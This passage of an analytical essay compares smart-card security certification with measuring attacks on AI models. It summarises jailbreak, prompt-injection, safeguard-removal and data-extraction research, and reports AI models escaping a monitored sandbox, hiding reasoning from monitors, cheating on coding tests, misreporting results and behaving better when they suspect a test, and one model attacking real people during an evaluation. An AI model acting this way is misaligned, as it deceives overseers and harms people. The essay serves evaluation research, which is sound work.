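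Finally, laboratories may have an **incentive** not to search thoroughly, because the developer usually pays them. Janovsky and colleagues argue that this conflict of interest undermines the whole system's credibility. The conflict could help explain why nobody reopened a question that earlier evaluations had apparently settled. But honest evaluators could have made the same mistake, and none of the published evidence shows that TÜViT was lenient. BSI continued to accept TÜViT's work, and a new AVA_VAN.5 certificate for an Infineon chip (BSI, 2026) again names it as the laboratory.

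### Few known failures among many certificates

Defenders of certification can reply that the known failures are rare. *Revisiting the analysis of references among Common Criteria certified products* (Janovský, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) reports almost six thousand Common Criteria certificates, and there are only a handful of famous attacks. The EUCLEAK attack took a specialist two years, on and off. Evaluators also find weaknesses that developers fix before the product goes on sale. The public never hears of these weaknesses, and nobody can observe the frauds that fixing them prevented.

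Known failures alone are not enough to judge the regime, and a low number of them is weak evidence of security when few people are looking. Outsiders lack the source code and often need a similar open card to practise on. NinjaLab, Roche's company, used such a card for both EUCLEAK and its 2021 attack on the Titan key. Flaws in chips that have no similar open card may remain undiscovered.

Counting certificates can also mislead, because many of them depend on the same code. EUCLEAK can count as one failure or as about 80.

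### Data that could settle the question

Certification bodies already hold some of the most useful evidence. Without revealing technical details, they could publish how many weaknesses laboratories found before certification, what score each attack received and whether the developer fixed the problem. Evidence that developers fixed many serious weaknesses before certification would support the defenders' argument.

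For products that researchers later broke, certification bodies could also disclose whether the laboratory had considered the attack and, if so, why it rejected it. This would distinguish attacks that nobody thought of from those that evaluators underestimated or placed outside the scope. Comparing the certificate's date with the date the technique became public would help identify attacks that were new when the product was certified.

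A more direct test would be to give a second laboratory a random selection of certified chips and the same access the first laboratory had, but not the first laboratory's results. Suppose the first laboratory found 8 serious weaknesses before certification, the second found 6 in the same original versions, and 4 were found by both. If the two searches were independent, a standard estimate of the total would be 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The laboratories found 10 different weaknesses between them, so about 2 would remain undiscovered.

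However, laboratories that share a catalogue of attacks are not fully independent. They would tend to find the same weaknesses and miss the same ones, so the estimate would be too low. Certification bodies could reduce this problem by planting known flaws in test chips and counting how many each laboratory finds.

To test the role of incentives, researchers would have to compare similar products, some with evaluations paid for by developers and others with evaluations paid for by buyers. To find out whether certification improves security, they would have to attack certified and uncertified chips of the same type with equal effort. Janovsky and colleagues recommend simpler steps, including publishing why certificates end and designing tests that others can repeat.

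## What changes when the target is behaviour, not a fixed secret

Evaluators missed the EUCLEAK flaw for 14 years, but once Roche had extracted a private key from a YubiKey, the attack was indisputable because the key produced valid signatures. Tests of an AI model's behaviour seldom give such a clear result, and several parts of chip certification depend on having one.

### What a fixed secret gives the evaluator

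When the target is a secret key, evaluators can check exactly whether an attack succeeded. They encrypt a known message with the recovered key and compare the result with the device's output. A wrong AES-128 key would match a 16-byte output by chance about once in 2^128 tries, so a match confirms that the recovered key is correct.

Evaluators can also measure partial progress. On a sample with known secrets, they can calculate the key rank after each batch of traces. Suppose the rank falls from 2^128 to 2^95 after 1,000 traces and to 2^62 after 2,000. The attack hasn't recovered the key yet, but at that rate the rank will fall below 2^32 after about 3,000 traces in total, and an ordinary computer can then finish the search.

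Information theory gives this kind of extrapolation some support, because it sets a minimum number of traces that any attack needs, however good its analysis.

### The minimum number of traces

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A random 128-bit key has an entropy of 128 bits, and each bit of information an attacker gains halves the number of likely candidates, on average. If the key's entropy is H bits and each trace reveals at most I bits about it, recovering the key with near certainty requires

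number of traces ≥ H / I

If each trace leaks 0.01 bits, recovering a 128-bit key takes at least 12,800 traces. An attacker who can search 2^32 candidates needs only 96 bits from the traces, which lowers the minimum to 9,600.

*Best Information is Most Successful* (de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues, 2019) proves the bound for a single key byte. The proof assumes that the key is fixed, that all its values are equally likely, that the attacker knows the inputs, and that the noise is independent from trace to trace. If the byte leaks 0.01 bits per trace, an attacker needs at least 800 traces to recover it with near certainty, and at least 300 for a 50% chance of success.

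An attacker can reuse the same traces for every byte of the key. If a trace reveals 0.01 bits about each of the 16 bytes, it may reveal 0.16 bits in total, and the minimum for the whole key is still 800 traces. The minimum is 12,800 only if each trace reveals 0.01 bits about the entire key.

When the noise follows a normal distribution, a simple formula limits the information in a trace:

I ≤ ½ log₂(1 + SNR)

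The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise. On the smart card in the first example, the gap is 5 units and the standard deviation is about 10, so the signal variance is 6.25 and the noise variance is about 100. Each trace therefore reveals at most about 0.044 bits, and an attack that uses only this leak needs at least about 180 traces to recover the byte.

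De Chérisey and colleagues compared their predictions with public measurements of a chip running DES, an older cipher that uses eight lookup tables, each with 6 bits of key. For the first table, the basic formula gives a minimum of about 60 traces. A refined version predicts 112 for a 99% success rate, and a simple attack needed 230. Across all eight tables, the refined predictions ranged from 107 to 243 traces, and the attack needed 190 to 450. The refined predictions were fairly close, but they rely partly on a curve fitted to simulations, so they are not strictly a proven limit.

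Masking sharply raises the minimum number of traces an attacker needs. *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the basic formula puts this minimum far too low for a masked device, because it counts everything the traces reveal about the random shares, most of which tells the attacker nothing about the key. Counting only what the traces reveal about the sensitive value hidden by the shares gives a more realistic minimum.

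*A Nearly Tight Proof of Duc et al.'s Conjectured Security Bound* (Masure, Rioul and Standaert, 2022) gives a minimum number of traces an attack needs, which is inversely proportional to the product of the information leaked by each share. If every share leaks 0.01 bits, each extra share multiplies that minimum by roughly 100. If the device is less noisy and every share leaks half a bit, an extra share only doubles it.

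*Removing the Field Size Loss from Duc et al.'s Conjectured Bound* (Béguinot, Cheng et al., 2023) studies limits that evaluators can calculate by measuring each share separately, without running the full attack. This helps with chips that would take too long to break in a laboratory. But the shares have to leak independently, and real chips can violate that assumption, as NinjaLab found when masked code leaked despite a security proof.

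### Where chip testing relies on judgement

The bound is only as good as the estimate of how much a trace reveals. A badly placed probe makes the leak look smaller and the chip look safer. Azouaoui and colleagues assess how close current methods come to the best possible at each step of an evaluation:

| Step | How close to the best possible |
|---|---|
| Measuring the signal and filtering out noise | Unknown, because it depends on engineering skill |
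| Finding leaks and matching them to operations | Well understood if evaluators know the keys and random numbers, but often hard otherwise |
| Modelling the leakage | Difficult with many shares, even with full access |
| Extracting information with a good model | Close |
| Combining the information one part of the key at a time | Close |
| Attacking the whole key at once | Uncertain, because it depends on settings found by trial and error |

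Neither chip evaluators nor AI evaluators can prove that they have found the best attack. Chip evaluators can check exactly whether an attack succeeded, but AI evaluators often can't.

### Judging harm

*Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of BSI, 2020) distinguishes attacks on confidentiality, which expose protected data, from attacks on integrity, which can make an AI system produce wrong outputs. Recovering a chip's key is an attack on confidentiality, while a jailbreak is closer to an attack on integrity because it makes the model behave in a way its developer tried to prevent.

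Someone then has to judge whether the resulting behaviour is harmful. A model's instructions for making a dangerous substance may be wrong, or may add nothing to a public textbook. Nobody can settle the matter by following the instructions, so a specialist has to assess them. That may take hours, and two specialists may disagree.

Evaluators who test thousands of responses usually have to rely on a grading program, often another AI model. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 responses are harmful, and the grader flags all 10 but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers then have to sort through about 1,000 false alarms.

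Reviewers can also be wrong when they overrule the grader. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes testing whether Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, cheats on programming tasks. The grader flagged some attempts, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice first suspected bugs in the grader. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

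Some behaviour is much easier to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran models in a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a program can do) while a monitoring program tracked their actions. Whether a model left the sandbox and whether the monitor raised an alarm are matters of fact.

凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the research, reports that in the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards turned off. An evaluator would still have to decide which of these conditions a certificate should assume, but would not have to decide whether an escape took place.

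### Many ways to succeed

The trace bound has no direct equivalent for harmful behaviour, because its formula uses the entropy of a single hidden value, such as an AES key. Harmful instructions have no such value, since they can take countless forms, in any language, as prose, code or a story.

An evaluator can create a fixed target by writing a list of forbidden questions and the facts a useful answer to each must contain. This makes scoring more consistent, but the result applies only to those questions. A developer who knows the list could also train the model to refuse the listed questions without making it safer in general.

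Different attacks on a chip can all recover the same key, so a laboratory can directly compare the effort each one takes. With an AI model, one jailbreak may produce a complete answer to an easy question, while another produces a vague answer to a dangerous one. An evaluator has to decide which failure is worse before comparing the effort.

### Partial success

A falling key rank shows that an attack is making progress. Progress against a model's safeguards is harder to interpret. A model may explain the general principles of a dangerous process but refuse the one step an attacker can't work out alone. A jailbreak that works on 60% of test questions may fail on all of the most dangerous ones, if the developer protected those most carefully.

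A long series of safe responses can also be misleading. Berghoff and colleagues describe an image recognition system trained on data that an attacker had tampered with. It recognises ordinary stop signs correctly, but reads a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. The system would pass every test that used ordinary signs, and running more of those tests would not reveal the error.

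Chip evaluations can produce similar surprises, as the white-box attack on ANSSI's masked AES program showed. Key rank is a reliable guide only to the attack the evaluator is already carrying out, and it does not show whether a better one exists.

Extrapolation is also possible for AI models. Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of random variations of the same request and found that the success rate rose along a fairly regular curve (*Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, 2024). Evaluators could use such a curve to estimate how often a larger number of attempts would succeed. The estimate would not cover a different kind of attack, and it depends on how accurately the grader recognises success.

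### Harmless answers that add up

An attacker can sometimes avoid forbidden questions by splitting a harmful project into parts, asking about each separately and assembling the answers. Questions about a chemical's properties, a piece of laboratory equipment and a shipping rule may all have ordinary purposes. The model might answer each correctly and within its developer's policy, and the attacker would still get what they wanted.

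Glukhov, Han and colleagues built an attack of this kind in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024). It breaks a forbidden question into innocuous ones and combines the answers, and it extracted dangerous knowledge more effectively than the conventional jailbreaks they compared it with. They therefore propose measuring how much a set of answers increases someone's knowledge of the forbidden subject, instead of checking whether any single answer is forbidden. They also prove that limiting this leakage makes a model less useful, because the same facts help people with legitimate purposes.

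An attacker can split a harmful task between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt gave the difficult but innocent parts of a task to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the rest to a weaker model that refused less often. The combination succeeded at harmful tasks that neither model could reliably complete alone. An evaluation that tests one model in isolation would miss this risk.

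Side-channel attacks also combine pieces of information that are nearly useless on their own. In the signature attack described earlier, 4 bits from each of 140 signatures add up to 560 bits, more than enough to calculate a 256-bit signing key. The chip evaluator can add up the pieces because they all relate to one known secret. The value of an AI model's answers, however, depends on the attacker's goal and existing knowledge. For example, a beginner might need fifty answers to do what a chemist could do with one.

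A certification body could test whether a model's answers can be combined to help with a harmful project. It would name a few such projects and give evaluators a fixed number of questions, several accounts and other models to help them. Experts would then judge the assembled result. This would capture some of the risk, but whoever sets the test has to choose the projects and decide how much the evaluators know at the start.

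### Random outputs

A model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on another. If a request succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who makes 3,000 has a 95% chance.

A small test can easily miss such a weakness. If evaluators make n independent attempts and see no harmful answer, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To support a claim that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million attempts with no harmful answer, and the claim would cover only the kinds of request they tried.

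Chip measurements are random too, but averaging enough traces lets an attacker identify the correct key. Repeating a request to a model gives the attacker more chances to get a good answer, but it doesn't reveal a hidden correct value in the same way. The attacker also has to recognise a good answer among the bad ones, which may be hard for someone who needs the model's help.

Evaluators can make some tests repeatable by recording the random choices or setting the model to always pick its most likely next word. This makes the results easier to check, but customers may use other settings.

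### One model for every user

Millions of people may use identical copies of one model, so a universal jailbreak resembles a stolen master key, to which ENISA's rules assign no exploitation points. The comparison fits open-weight models best, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can block a published jailbreak within days.

Unlike a copied master key, a jailbreak may need adjusting for each new request. Safeguards can also make jailbreaks harder to find. The time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

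### Models that recognise tests

Some chips detect attacks and react by shutting down or erasing their keys. A light sensor on such a chip responds to a criminal's laser just as it does to a laboratory's, so the test results still apply outside the laboratory. An AI model may behave differently because its situation looks like a test, and then the results may not apply to ordinary use.

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. Neither finding shows how much the models' actions changed as a result.

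Evaluators usually notice such suspicions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this method may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

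Models can now solve harder problems without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A model could therefore recognise a test without leaving any written sign of it.

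Anthropic also looks for test awareness in a model's internal activity. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's published results for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, investigators linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

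Peralice measured such an effect in one programming task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, but if the effect is real, an evaluator who included that line would have seen about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating.

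*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models dealt with warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model what the test was meant to measure changed its performance substantially, with true and false descriptions having opposite effects, but telling it only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Some models had apparently misunderstood what the tests were for.

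The bias can therefore go in either direction, so a certification body can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. It could ask evaluators to vary the signs that reveal a test and report how much the results change. It could also compare test results with records of real use, if the developer provides them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

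Bad behaviour still matters when a model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reproduced the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model believed it was in a simulation.

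Test awareness undermines a clean result more than a failure. Attack code that evaluators obtain from a model works whether or not the model detected the test, but if the model behaves well throughout, evaluators also need some reason to think it would do the same elsewhere. The problem may be smaller for jailbreaks, since real attackers can send exactly the same text as the evaluators.

### Fixed secrets inside AI systems

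AI systems also contain the kind of secrets that chip evaluators know how to test, such as signing keys, private records in the training data and the model's weights. Evaluators can check an attack's result against the known secret, measure partial recovery and estimate how much information the attack gains.

Chip evaluation fits signing keys best. If an AI agent signs payments with a key held in a certified chip, the chip's existing evaluation still applies. It measures how hard the key is to extract, but not how hard it is to trick the agent into signing the wrong payment.

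Some agents instead receive passwords or keys in the text they read. Evaluators can test for leaks exactly by putting a random key there and searching the model's replies for it, including in encoded form. But the trace bound gives little assurance, because one reply can reveal an entire 128-bit key in 32 characters, whereas a chip may leak only a fraction of a bit per trace.

**Training records** can also reappear in a model's replies. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 came from the training data, some of which contained people's contact details. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made ChatGPT depart from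 its usual behaviour and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200.

There is even a close equivalent of key rank. Carlini, Liu and colleagues, in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), insert a random secret into the training data and then rank all possible values by how likely the trained model considers them. They call their measure exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

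A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values, or about 30 bits. If the true number ranks 1,000th by the model's likelihood, the exposure is about 20 bits, and an attacker needs to try only about 1,000 candidates. Evaluators can measure this before anyone extracts the number. But the developer must insert the number into the training data first, and the result may not hold for records that appear more often or in a different form. A paraphrased medical record can also violate someone's privacy without matching the original, so evaluators still need to use judgement.

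A model's weights are a much larger secret than a cryptographic key, but they can be recovered in much the same way. In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues used classic side-channel methods to recover the structure and weights of small neural networks from electromagnetic measurements of the simple processors running them. The networks were tiny compared with today's language models, but the experiment needed no new theory of evaluation.

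Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They had only ordinary paid access and used the information about word probabilities in the replies. OpenAI confirmed the result was accurate. The final layer is a small part of a model and isn't enough to run it. OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder.

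The trace bound helps explain why copying all the weights through replies is much harder. A model with 10 billion weights stored at 16 bits each takes up 160 billion bits. A reply of 1,000 words or word fragments, each chosen from 100,000 possibilities, can carry at most about 16,600 bits. If the weights were as unpredictable as a random key, an attacker would need at least 9.6 million replies. But an attacker may settle for different weights that behave similarly, and can train them on far fewer replies. An evaluator can apply the chip regime to theft of the exact weights, including theft from the developer's servers, but must judge whether an imitation is close enough to count as theft.

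Conversations with a model can also leak through side channels. Many services send a reply over an encrypted connection one word or fragment at a time, and the size of each packet can reveal the length of the text inside. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained a language model to guess replies from these lengths. They reconstructed 29% of replies accurately and identified the topic of 55%. A laboratory could repeat this attack on known conversations, measure how much it recovers and test whether padding every packet to the same size stops it.

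## Measuring attack budgets against AI models

ISO and IEC are preparing a standard, ISO/IEC 25959, that would score attacks on AI systems by the effort they need, much as ENISA's table does for smart cards. AI companies and government researchers have begun to measure how many hours, attempts and processors it takes to get past a model's safeguards. Most of the successful attacks they have measured would score too few points for even the lowest rating in the smart card table.

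### A points table for deep learning

Image recognition systems and language models both use deep learning, in which developers train a neural network with many layers on a large number of examples. The British Standards Institution published the proposal for the new standard as *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*.

The proposal starts from the problem that evaluators must search public sources for attacks that might work on a product, and deep learning has too many to read. From 2022 to 2024, researchers published about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow", a common software flaw. An adversarial attack changes an input so that a model misreads it. For example, a small patch can make a car's camera mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

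If evaluators could score each published attack, they could set aside those that need more effort than the product claims to resist. The general Common Criteria table is too vague for this, and its four levels of attack potential don't match the three assurance levels in EU law. Smart card specialists had adapted the general table to their own products, and the proposal would do the same for deep learning. It keeps the general table's five factors (time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment) but would express them in terms that researchers already use:

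- the number of queries the attacker sends to the model
- the computing time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models
- whether the attacker has black-box or white-box access
- how noticeable the manipulation is to a person

The proposal also links the attacker's knowledge to the product's use. For low-risk uses, evaluators would focus on black-box attacks that need little skill. For a shop checkout that recognises goods by camera, they would test physical attacks that researchers have shown to work in the real world, such as a sticker that makes an expensive item look like a cheap one. For high-risk uses such as autonomous driving, they would assume an attacker who knows the training data, the model's design and details of its defences.

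This makes sense while the model's internals are secret, because an attack that requires them takes more effort. It works badly for open-weight models. Anyone can download the internals, so a white-box attack may be the easiest one, and the smart card rules give no points for public knowledge. A laboratory that reserved white-box attacks for high-risk products could miss the easiest attacks on all other products.

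The formal scope is image recognition, although the proposal allows use in other fields "where desired". The project's editor wants to go further, and planned to discuss threats to language models and to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, in a talk at the International Common Criteria Conference, *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026). Eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States are writing realistic attack scenarios to score. They may later start a separate project to test the scores on a model product.

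DIN, the German standards body, lists the document as a working draft and gives the project's start date as 18 September 2025. In mid-2026, ISO had it in the preparatory stage, and it still had to go through the committee, enquiry and approval stages before publication.

The editors may also find that a single total hides too much detail. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring the risk of attacks on machine learning in autonomous vehicles, reports the attacker's effort as four separate values because its developers found no sound way to combine them.

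### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how long specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counts only if it reliably extracts forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. A specialist jailbroke the first in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Jailbreaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in one of AISI's early tests, four models gave harmful answers 90% to 100% of the time when researchers tried the same simple attacks five times.

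Progress has been uneven. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team, which simulates attacks, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that unlocking biological misuse took 5 hours, but unlocking other harmful requests took only 10 minutes. AISI also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The work a developer puts into safeguards matters much more, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model is harder to break.

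In 2026, AISI tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, on requests for help with cyberattacks. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

Expert hours are only part of the budget because they leave out the work that machines do. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the red team used its own program to send a model thousands of prompts until it complied. Expert hours also leave out what the team learned from breaking earlier models. ENISA's rules would exclude that advantage, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer. Each figure comes from one team's search, so another team might have found a jailbreak much sooner or later.

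### Public bounties

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, the separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked them to find one method that would make the model answer in detail. They estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate may be too high because it relies partly on hours that participants reported themselves.

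In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four later systems, using eight questions and a top prize of $25,000 to $35,000. They first had an unprotected model answer each question and listed the important details in its answers. An attack succeeded on a question if the protected model's answer received at least half the unprotected model's score. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

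| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Succeeded on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production version looks the strongest, but the evidence for ranking it above the others is limited. If it had been as weak as the first system, participants would have found an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the prizes before testing the last two systems.

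It is also unclear which number should count as the attack budget. The one person who found a high-risk vulnerability in the production version needed 30 hours. All the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, or about ten months of full-time work for one person. A lucky or talented attacker might need only 30 hours, but the total is closer to what an attacker should expect to spend. In the identification phase of the smart card table, 30 hours would score 2 points for time, while ten months would score at least 5.

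A prize gives some idea of an attack's cost in money, because people stop looking when the reward no longer seems worth the effort. The top prize here comes to about $20 per hour of participants' time. That is low pay for an expert, so the result is weak evidence of what a criminal group or a government with more to gain could do. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools.

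Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two jailbreaks, accuracy fell to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Chip evaluators don't need to measure this, since a stolen key works equally well however the attacker obtained it. A table for AI models would have to record both the effort an attack takes and the quality of the model's output.

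### Success against the number of attempts

Another way to express a budget is to count attempts. OpenAI does this in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for attackers that converse with the model and adapt to its answers. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is closer to chip certification than averaging over the attempts would be, because one successful attack is enough for the model to fail.

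The security company Gray Swan tested AI models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. It used 1,810 attacks from earlier public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6 Astra and a 27.0% chance against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

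The success rate after 100 attempts is hard to predict from the rate after 15. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and each attempt independent, 8.5% after 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt and about 45% after 100. But a few scenarios might account for nearly all the successes, in which case the rate would stay close to 8.5% however often the attacker tried. A certificate would need the whole curve of success rate against number of attempts, preferably with a separate curve for each kind of harm.

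The result also depends heavily on the attacker. OpenAI's automated attacker failed 99.79% of the time when it tried similar hidden instructions on GPT-6 Astra. That figure is an average over single queries, so it isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, but a customer who saw only OpenAI's figure would get a very different impression of the model from one who saw only Gray Swan's.

### Removing safeguards from open-weight models

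When an attacker fine-tunes a model until it stops refusing, the natural unit for the attack budget is the training step, which adjusts the weights slightly using a small batch of examples.

An attack on an AI model can require a very small budget. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. With an open-weight model, the attacker doesn't need the developer's service and can also switch off any separate screening programs. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

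Developers can raise the number of fine-tuning steps an attack needs by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models this way, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of text about biological threats. The models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

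A single high-end GPU can complete the ten thousand training steps in a little over a day, because the models were small, with 6.9 billion weights. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token, or about 1.2 × 10^19 in total. Finding and preparing suitable text may take the attacker longer than the training. Step counts are useful for comparing defences on one model, but a certification body would have to convert them into time, skill and equipment.

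Tests can also make these defences look more durable than they are. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the fine-tuning set-up could defeat safeguards that had appeared durable in their developers' tests.

### Why fixed test sets overstate resistance

Many developers test a defence against a list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how unreliable this is. The researchers designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

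Their automated attacks all work in a loop. A program proposes a prompt, sends it to the protected model, scores the response and uses the score to improve the next prompt. The attack therefore adapts to whatever defence it meets, which a fixed list can't do. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Success of known attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two methods that restate or mark the user's instructions | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
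| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, a program that screens for attacks | Not stated | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Passing an automated test, even an adaptive one, is therefore weak evidence that a model would withstand a determined human attacker.

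Fixed lists of attacks overstate a model's resistance. The developer may have trained the model on the same attacks or similar ones, in which case the test partly measures memory. The attacks were also written for older models with different defences. Public lists cover only a small share of the ways to phrase a request, and a real attacker can use a phrasing that isn't on them.

A fixed list can distort comparisons between models too. OpenAI built one of its tests from prompts that automated attackers designed to break earlier GPT models, and it notes that those models were expected to score low. A new model will look better on such a list even if other attacks would work just as well against it. To reduce the problem, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training GPT-6 Astra. On another of its test sets, on cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests,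 compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers help track progress inside one company, but they don't measure how much effort an attacker would need.

Chip evaluators have had the same problem with leakage detection tests, because a device can pass them and still be broken by an attack designed for its particular countermeasures. An AI laboratory could use a fixed list of attacks the way chip laboratories use their catalogue, as a starting point for attacks adapted to the product.

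Attackers also succeed more often when they know how a defence works. MELON, for example, runs an agent a second time with a different, hidden task and checks whether the agent repeats the same suspicious actions. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without a description of how it worked, and 95% of the time with a full description.

Nasr and colleagues don't provide attack budgets, however. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break within a day offers no real security. A smart card evaluator would accept some breakable defences, provided the attack is difficult enough. A laboratory could combine the two approaches by recording the resources each adaptive attack used before it succeeded.

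### What a robustness certificate guarantees

For some models, researchers can prove that no attack of a certain kind exists. Such a proof, called a robustness certificate, shows that the model will give the same answer for every input within a certain distance of a particular one. Robustness certificates are unrelated to the certificates that certification bodies issue.

The simplest version compares two numbers. Suppose a model recognises a stop sign, and its score for "stop sign" exceeds the next highest score by m. Suppose also that changing the image by a distance d can change this gap by at most L × d. The answer then can't change as long as the distance is less than

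radius = m / L

If the gap is 2 and L is 10, the model is safe against every change smaller than 0.2. Unlike testing, this guarantee also covers attacks within that limit that nobody has thought of yet.

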